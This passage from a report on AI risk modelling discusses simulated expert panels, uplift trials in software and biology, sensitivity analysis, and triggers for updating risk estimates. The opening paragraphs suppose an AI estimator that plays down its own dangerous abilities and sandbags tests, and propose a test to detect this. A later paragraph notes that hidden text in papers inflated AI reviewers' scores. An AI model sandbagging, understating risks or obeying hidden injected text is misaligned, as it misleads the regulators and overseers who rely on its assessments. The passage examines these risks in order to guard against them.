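In a simulated panel, the assessor is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce the estimates, and that model's own Cybench score of 55% set the level that SaferAI labelled current AI on that benchmark. A system trained to play down its dangerous abilities might give low estimates of what criminals could do with it. If it also underperformed on purpose in tests, its estimates would repeat the tests' error instead of exposing it. In SSHAC's terms, a party with such an interest should serve as a proponent, not an evaluator.

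SaferAI's question gives some protection, because it concerns a hypothetical system that can solve a certain task and does not name the estimator. Organisers can also choose an estimator from a different developer. Language models don't always understate the danger, as Opus 4.1's estimate of 175 attackers shows. Still, none of the checks described above would reveal this bias. Organisers could test for it by asking the estimator the same question three times, attributing the assessed system to the estimator's own developer, to a rival and to nobody. If the answers changed with the attribution, they would know not to use that estimator.

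### Would a regulator accept the result?

The EU's Code of Practice does not specify a method of risk modelling, so a company could try to rely on a simulated panel, but it would have trouble showing that the panel was valid. Hullman and Broska (2026) find little consensus on what it takes to show that language models can validly replace human participants in behavioural studies. SaferAI roughly followed an approach that they describe as "heuristic", which is to validate a simulation first and then use it. For AI risk, the questions used for validation differ from the ones that matter most.

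Because a run costs only $11, a company could vary the profiles, the wording and the language model until the total fell below the regulator's limit, then report only that run. *Just Ask the Model*, which compares language models with expert reviewers of research, cites 2026 work in which subtle changes to a task's framing systematically shifted the output. It also cites experiments in which invisible text inserted into papers raised their scores in simulated peer review. Whoever prepares the evidence for a simulated panel could influence the panel in the same way.

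A regulator could require the company to register the language model, the instructions and the number of runs in advance. The regulator could then repeat the whole exercise, which nobody can do with a human panel. Making someone responsible for the results is harder, because a named person would have to adopt and defend the simulated estimates, as SSHAC evaluators do. SaferAI's reviewer only checked the estimator's figures for implausible values, which is a much weaker commitment.

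### Uses that need less trust

Simulated experts are easier to justify where a human will check their output, such as when they are used to find unclear questions. In SaferAI's ransomware study, the evidence sheet listed a 30% payment rate and an average payment of $550,000 among victims who paid. One input to the risk model was the average ransom, but the question was unclear about whether to include victims who pay nothing. The human panel started from $550,000. In each Scalable Delphi panel, four of the five simulated experts started from 30% of that figure, or $165,000. Once the developers stated which average they meant, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000.

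The misunderstanding was easy to find because the developers could read the language models' working, but it did not appear in Opus 4.1's written reasons. The second round made matters worse. The one Opus 4.1 expert that had used the intended figure cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because the estimate was an outlier. Organisers who test their questions this way should therefore study the first round, before any feedback, and read the working. A trial run might have prevented some of the misunderstandings in SaferAI's pilot.

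Language models can also propose missing assumptions. For the invented model, the organisers could ask several language models for other routes to the same harm and for reasons why the number of groups might not stay at 200. A bad suggestion takes a reviewer a minute to read, and a good one could add a route that the analysts had missed. The experts should still write their own lists first. A long list from a language model is not evidence that the register is complete. *Just Ask the Model* cites a 2026 finding that AI reviews of research tend to cover less diverse themes than human reviews do.

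Simulated panels could also help organisers decide which parameters the experts should spend their time on. For the ransomware model, the two language models' estimates differed most on the number of attackers and the number of attempts. If the human panel had estimated only those two parameters, each expert would have given 10 estimates per round instead of 50. Organisers should also include a few randomly chosen parameters on which the language models agreed, because both can make the same mistake.

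## How can reviewed assumptions be tested against evidence, and when do they expire?

A panel can review dozens of assumptions, but analysts rarely have the resources to test more than a few of them. One of the trials described below took 153 people eight weeks. Sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a model's output changes when an assumption changes, helps analysts decide which tests are worth running.

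### Choosing what to test

In the review session, the analysts varied one parameter at a time to see which could bring the total below the regulator's $300m limit. To choose a test, they also need to know how much of the uncertainty in the total comes from each parameter. Because the model multiplies its parameters, they can divide the top of each range by the bottom and square the logarithm of the result. Each parameter's share of the sum of these squares is its share of the uncertainty, if the parameters are independent and the analysts are equally confident in every range.

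| Parameter, with AI assistance | Plausible range | Top divided by bottom | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 150 to 400 | 2.7 | 16% |
| Attempts per group per year | 6 to 10 | 1.7 | 4% |
| Chance of success, step 1 | 0.6 to 0.95 | 1.6 | 3% |
| Chance of success, step 2 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 1.2 | 1% |
| Chance of success, step 3 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 1.3 | 1% |
| Chance of success, step 4 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 5.0 | 43% |
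| Damage per success | $1m to $4m | 4.0 | 32% |

When the ranges are combined this way, the highest plausible total is about 12 times the lowest. Measuring step 1 perfectly would reduce that factor only to 11, while a rough study that narrowed the range for step 4 to between 0.3 and 0.5 would reduce it to 7.

The best test also depends on the question. If the regulator wants to know how many times AI multiplies the damage, step 4 and the damage per success cancel, because they have the same values with and without AI. The answer then depends on the attempts, step 1 and any newcomers. Analysts can divide the $190m uplift between the two parameters that change with Shapley values, which average each change's contribution over every possible order. The extra attempts account for about $118m and the easier step 1 for about $73m. If the dissenting investigator is right that step 1 rises only to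 0.65, the extra attempts still account for more of the uplift, at $105m against $18m.

A test is more useful if the experts disagree and can say what result would prove them wrong. When every expert gives a range of 0.1 to 0.5 for step 4, they are all uncertain but do not disagree. The investigator has a specific reason for her 0.65, which the analysts can test by checking how often attackers lack a password.

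The experts on SaferAI's ransomware panel disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Trials with volunteers measure how well or how fast people do a task, so the tests that researchers know how to run mostly concern the parameters on which the experts' estimates were already closest. Murray and colleagues suggest that evaluators use risk models to find where a new benchmark would reduce uncertainty most, but crime records may be more useful than a benchmark for estimating the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage.

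### Software developers and a forecast in the wrong direction

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared experts' expectations of AI assistance with a measurement. The 16 programmers in the study had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

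The researchers also described the study to outside experts and paid them according to the accuracy of their forecasts. The 34 economics experts expected AI to shorten the tasks by 39%, the 54 machine-learning experts expected 38%, and the developers expected 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers still thought AI had saved them 20% of their time.

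The forecasters' estimates of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged the effect of AI. A reviewer of a risk model could likewise know the baseline well and be wrong about the uplift.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for their result and found evidence for five. For example, the developers knew their own code so well that AI had little to add, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The researchers warn against applying the result to new projects, unfamiliar code or later AI systems.

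METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. By then many developers did not want to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the experiment to avoid doing them without AI. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger but calls its data very weak evidence of its size.

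Suppose the analysts of the invented model had raised the number of attempts from five to eight a year by assuming that AI cuts the time each attempt takes by 38%. The table shows how many attempts a year the other figures would have given if time were the attackers' only limit.

| Source of the figure | Change in time | Attempts per group per year | Expected yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 8.1 | $361m |
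| Developers' forecast | −24% | 6.6 | $295m |
| Measurement, early 2025 | +19% | 4.2 | $188m |
| Later estimate, original developers | −18% | 6.1 | $273m |
| Later estimate, new developers | −4% | 5.2 | $233m |

Only the experts' forecast puts the total above the $300m limit. But the interval for the later estimate of the original developers' task times runs from 38% shorter to 9% longer, which gives totals from $361m to $206m. That range spans the limit, so the estimate would not settle the regulator's decision. The trial also studied open-source programmers, not criminals. It is evidence about only one parameter, how fast skilled people work, and does not test whether AI attracts newcomers, makes a step more likely to succeed or increases the damage.

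METR has since tried other measures. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about the value of their work. The median answers implied that AI had multiplied it by 1.4 to 2, though METR sees reasons to doubt increases that large. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR avoided the problem of withheld tasks by asking every participant to speed up the same program, which trains an AI model. Participants with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what participants with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This 1.8-fold speed-up is between two AI systems, so it doesn't show how much faster either is than working without AI.

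Expectations have also been too low. In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi's commentary on the findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

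Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, but such reports may be unreliable, since the developers mistakenly believed that they had saved time. Experts expected too much of AI in the first trial, and METR's staff apparently expected too little at Anthropic, which is another reason not to adjust every estimate in the same direction.

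### Novices in a biology laboratory

An important assumption about biological risk is how much AI helps untrained people do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory between June and August 2025. Without being taught the methods, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

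The main outcome was completing three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

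Too few people finished for the trial to measure a moderate effect reliably. With the usual 5% significance test, an experiment would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, but only about 80 in each group to detect the invented model's rise from 60% to 80% at step 1. A trial of one common step can therefore be more informative than a trial of a whole chain that almost everyone fails.

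Other results were more favourable to AI. With language models, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the people with language models also reached nearly every intermediate stage. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is consistent with a risk model that assumes AI multiplies novices' success at such a task by 1.5, but hard to reconcile with one that assumes a factor of five.

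*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a much larger effect for work done on computers. Access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. An analyst who applied that increase to laboratory work would be assuming that answering a question and carrying out a procedure are equally hard. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study found YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

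The laboratory trial measured novices' chance of success at certain steps. It did not test whether anyone wants to cause an epidemic, whether they could obtain equipment and materials in secret, or how much AI helps a trained biologist. It also used AI systems from mid-2025, and METR's first trial used systems from early 2025, so neither result shows how systems from late 2026 would affect the same people's performance.

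### Writing the prediction down first

Jackson and colleagues propose comparing the results of such trials with a risk model's estimates before feeding the results into the model. The order matters because once analysts have changed a parameter to match a trial, the model's agreement with that trial is no longer evidence for the model.

Preregistration makes the comparison stricter because researchers deposit a dated statement of what they will measure and how they will analyse it before they see the results. Hong and colleagues preregistered their main outcome, which prevented them from later making the better result on growing cells the main one. A plan like this does not record what anyone expected to find, so a test of experts also needs their forecasts. Because METR's experts gave theirs as numbers, nobody can now reinterpret those forecasts as cautious.

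To test entry 9 of the invented register, the organisers could run 100 attempts at step 1 with AI against realistic defences. Most of the panel would predict about 80 successes, and the investigator would predict 65. If 66 attempts succeeded and the attempts were independent, that result would be about 200 times as probable under her estimate as under theirs. Seven successes in ten attempts would hardly distinguish the two estimates, since that result is only 1.25 times as probable under hers.

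Both sides must also accept the design in advance. The investigator thinks attackers fail because they have no stolen password. If the organisers gave every team a password, 80 successes would not be evidence against her view. If the panel lost, its members might object that the volunteers were students and not criminals. They should raise this before the trial, when the organisers can still recruit professional testers or agree how much the difference matters.

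Even a fair trial can become outdated, because by the time the results appear, the defences it tested may be old and the AI system may have a more capable successor. The preregistration should therefore name the system, the defences and the period that the prediction covers. Otherwise the losing side can claim that it meant a different system.

### Comparing a model with recorded attacks

Threat intelligence, the information that security firms and authorities collect about attackers and their methods, covers real criminals and can help test the quantities that trials miss. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If yearly records show no increase, analysts know to review the model. But SaferAI used threat intelligence to set its baselines, so the same records cannot also provide an independent test. Analysts would have to leave a year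 or a source out of the baselines and use it for testing.

Even a clear prediction may be hard to judge when defences change along with AI. The invented model predicts that AI will raise the number of successful attacks from 84 a year to 179. Suppose AI has exactly that effect, but companies also install a defence that halves the chance of success at step 4. There would then be 90 successful attacks a year, close to the original 84, so AI would seem to have made almost no difference. But without AI, the defence would have reduced the number to 42, so AI would still have more than doubled it.

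Predicting the intermediate quantities makes such an error easier to detect. In the model, yearly attempts rise from 1,000 to 1,600, and the share getting past step 1 rises from 60% to 80%. A defence that works only at step 4 changes neither figure. Firms that record failed attacks could provide both figures, although their customers may be better defended than most targets. Companies that run AI systems also have usage logs, which Jackson and colleagues list among the sources for monitoring how attackers use AI.

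Changes in reporting cause a similar problem. If one victim in four reports an attack, a rise from 84 to 179 attacks appears as a rise from 21 to 45. If publicity about AI raises the reporting rate to one in three by the second count, that count becomes 60, and attacks seem to have nearly tripled when they have only about doubled. Analysts can reduce this problem by following the same group of firms over time.

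Backtesting lets analysts test a model without waiting for new events. They give the model only the evidence available on some earlier date, use it to predict the following period, and compare the prediction with what happened. For the invented model, they could enter AI systems' benchmark scores from the end of 2024 and predict the attacks of 2025.

People who know what happened in 2025 cannot easily estimate as if they did not, and a language model may have been trained on reports of it. Jackson and colleagues also report that damage estimates vary so much between sources that backtesting is hard even where records exist. If one source put the year's damage at $120m and another at $500m, risk models predicting $168m and $358m would both seem acceptable.

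Backtests also cover only the abilities that AI systems had at the time. The attacks of 2025 could test SaferAI's estimates for the easier benchmark tasks, but not the estimates that matter for the next release, which are for tasks that no system could yet solve. A risk model could pass backtests for several years and then fail when AI first gives criminals a new kind of help.

Jackson and colleagues discuss building the changes into the model, for example with values that depend on the date and rules for how defenders respond. This would better represent the contest between attackers and defenders, but each rule requires estimating more numbers. Analysts could instead use a simpler model and update it often, though workshop participants feared the field lacked the resources to do so.

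### When an estimate is out of date

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI-enabled biological risk shows how quickly an assumption can expire. The institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system could match a team of top virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The typical specialist did not expect AI to reach that level until about 2030. The institute compared the forecasts with tests run in 2025, which indicated that OpenAI's o3 had reached it in April of that year.

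The experts were wrong about the date, but readers could still use their conditional estimate to update the risk once the condition was met. The chance of at least one such epidemic over five years is about 1.5% at an annual risk of 0.3%, and 7.3% at an annual risk of 1.5%. A government that had waited until 2030 to review the study would have used the lower figure until then, even though the panel's condition for the higher one had already been met.

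The 1.5% figure may still be wrong. When the experts imagined a system matching virologists in 2030, they may have assumed that it would be more capable overall than o3, or that criminals would have had longer to learn to use it. The early success could also mean that the test was easier, or less closely related to making a pathogen, than they had thought. Hong and colleagues point out that such tests don't measure hands-on skill, and their trial found no clear effect on whether participants finished the work. Meeting a condition early is therefore a reason to reconvene the panel and ask whether its members still accept the link between the test and the risk. Until they answer, 1.5% is the panel's only estimate for the current situation.

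The same specialists thought that safeguards on AI models, combined with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, would bring the risk back to about 0.4%. That estimate would need revisiting if, for instance, someone published a model of similar ability that anyone could run without safeguards.

### Naming the events that reopen a review

Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues did not agree on how often to update a risk model. They generally agreed that changes in the evidence should prompt an update, and that a fixed schedule alone was not enough. Their examples of such changes were a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack campaign, the results of a new evaluation and the failure of a core assumption. Analysts who follow only a fixed schedule may update too rarely when AI is changing fast and waste effort when nothing important has changed.

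The register already lists what would overturn each assumption, but a phrase like "many first-time attackers" is too vague to prompt a review. A usable trigger specifies a number or a recognisable event, and the register should also name the person who watches for it. These are example triggers for the invented model.

| Assumption | Event that reopens it | What the analysts do |
|---|---|---|
| The number of groups stays at 200 (entry 3) | Police identify 20 first-time groups in a quarter | Ask the panel about the number of groups and their chances at every step |
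| A system that solves the exercise raises step 1 to 0.8 (entry 9) | A trial with realistic defences reports its results | Compare them with the recorded predictions, then ask the panel again |
| The chance at step 4 is 0.4 | Half of a monitored group of firms install a new defence | Re-estimate the step with and without AI |
| There is no second route past step 4 | Investigators document an attack that used one | Rebuild that part of the model |
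| Each success costs $2m | Average insurance claims leave the $1m to $4m range | Check the claims and recalculate |

If a new AI system solves a harder task for which the experts have already given estimates, the analysts can simply recalculate with those estimates. But once a system solves every task in the benchmark, the scores can no longer distinguish it from a more capable successor, so the experts need a new measure.

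A trigger that is too sensitive will waste the panel's time. The invented model predicts about 15 successful attacks a month with AI. If the analysts called a review whenever a monthly count was at least 25% above the prediction, chance alone would cause a review about once every six months. With quarterly counts, this would happen about once every 17 quarters, but the analysts would notice a real increase later. Real attacks often come in clusters, which makes false alarms more common than these figures suggest.

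For an AI company, waiting until a model's public release to review assumptions may also be too late. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic came from unreleased internal models. A company's register could require a review when a model finishes training and again before staff use it widely. An outside analyst who cannot see those events needs the company to report them.

Calendar dates are still useful because a trigger works only if someone is monitoring the data. Police may stop counting new groups, a firm may stop publishing its data, or several parameters may each change too little to activate a trigger. If the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per success all rose by 15%, total damage would rise by 52%. Every six months, reviewers could start by checking whether each source still exists and how far each parameter has moved.

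The register also needs a rule for the weeks between a trigger and the panel's new answer. Suppose a trial casts doubt on the figure of 0.8 for step 1. The analysts could mark it as expired and give the regulator the totals for both ends of its plausible range, $269m at 0.6 and $426m at 0.95. The regulator could then keep the safeguards in place until the panel has met.
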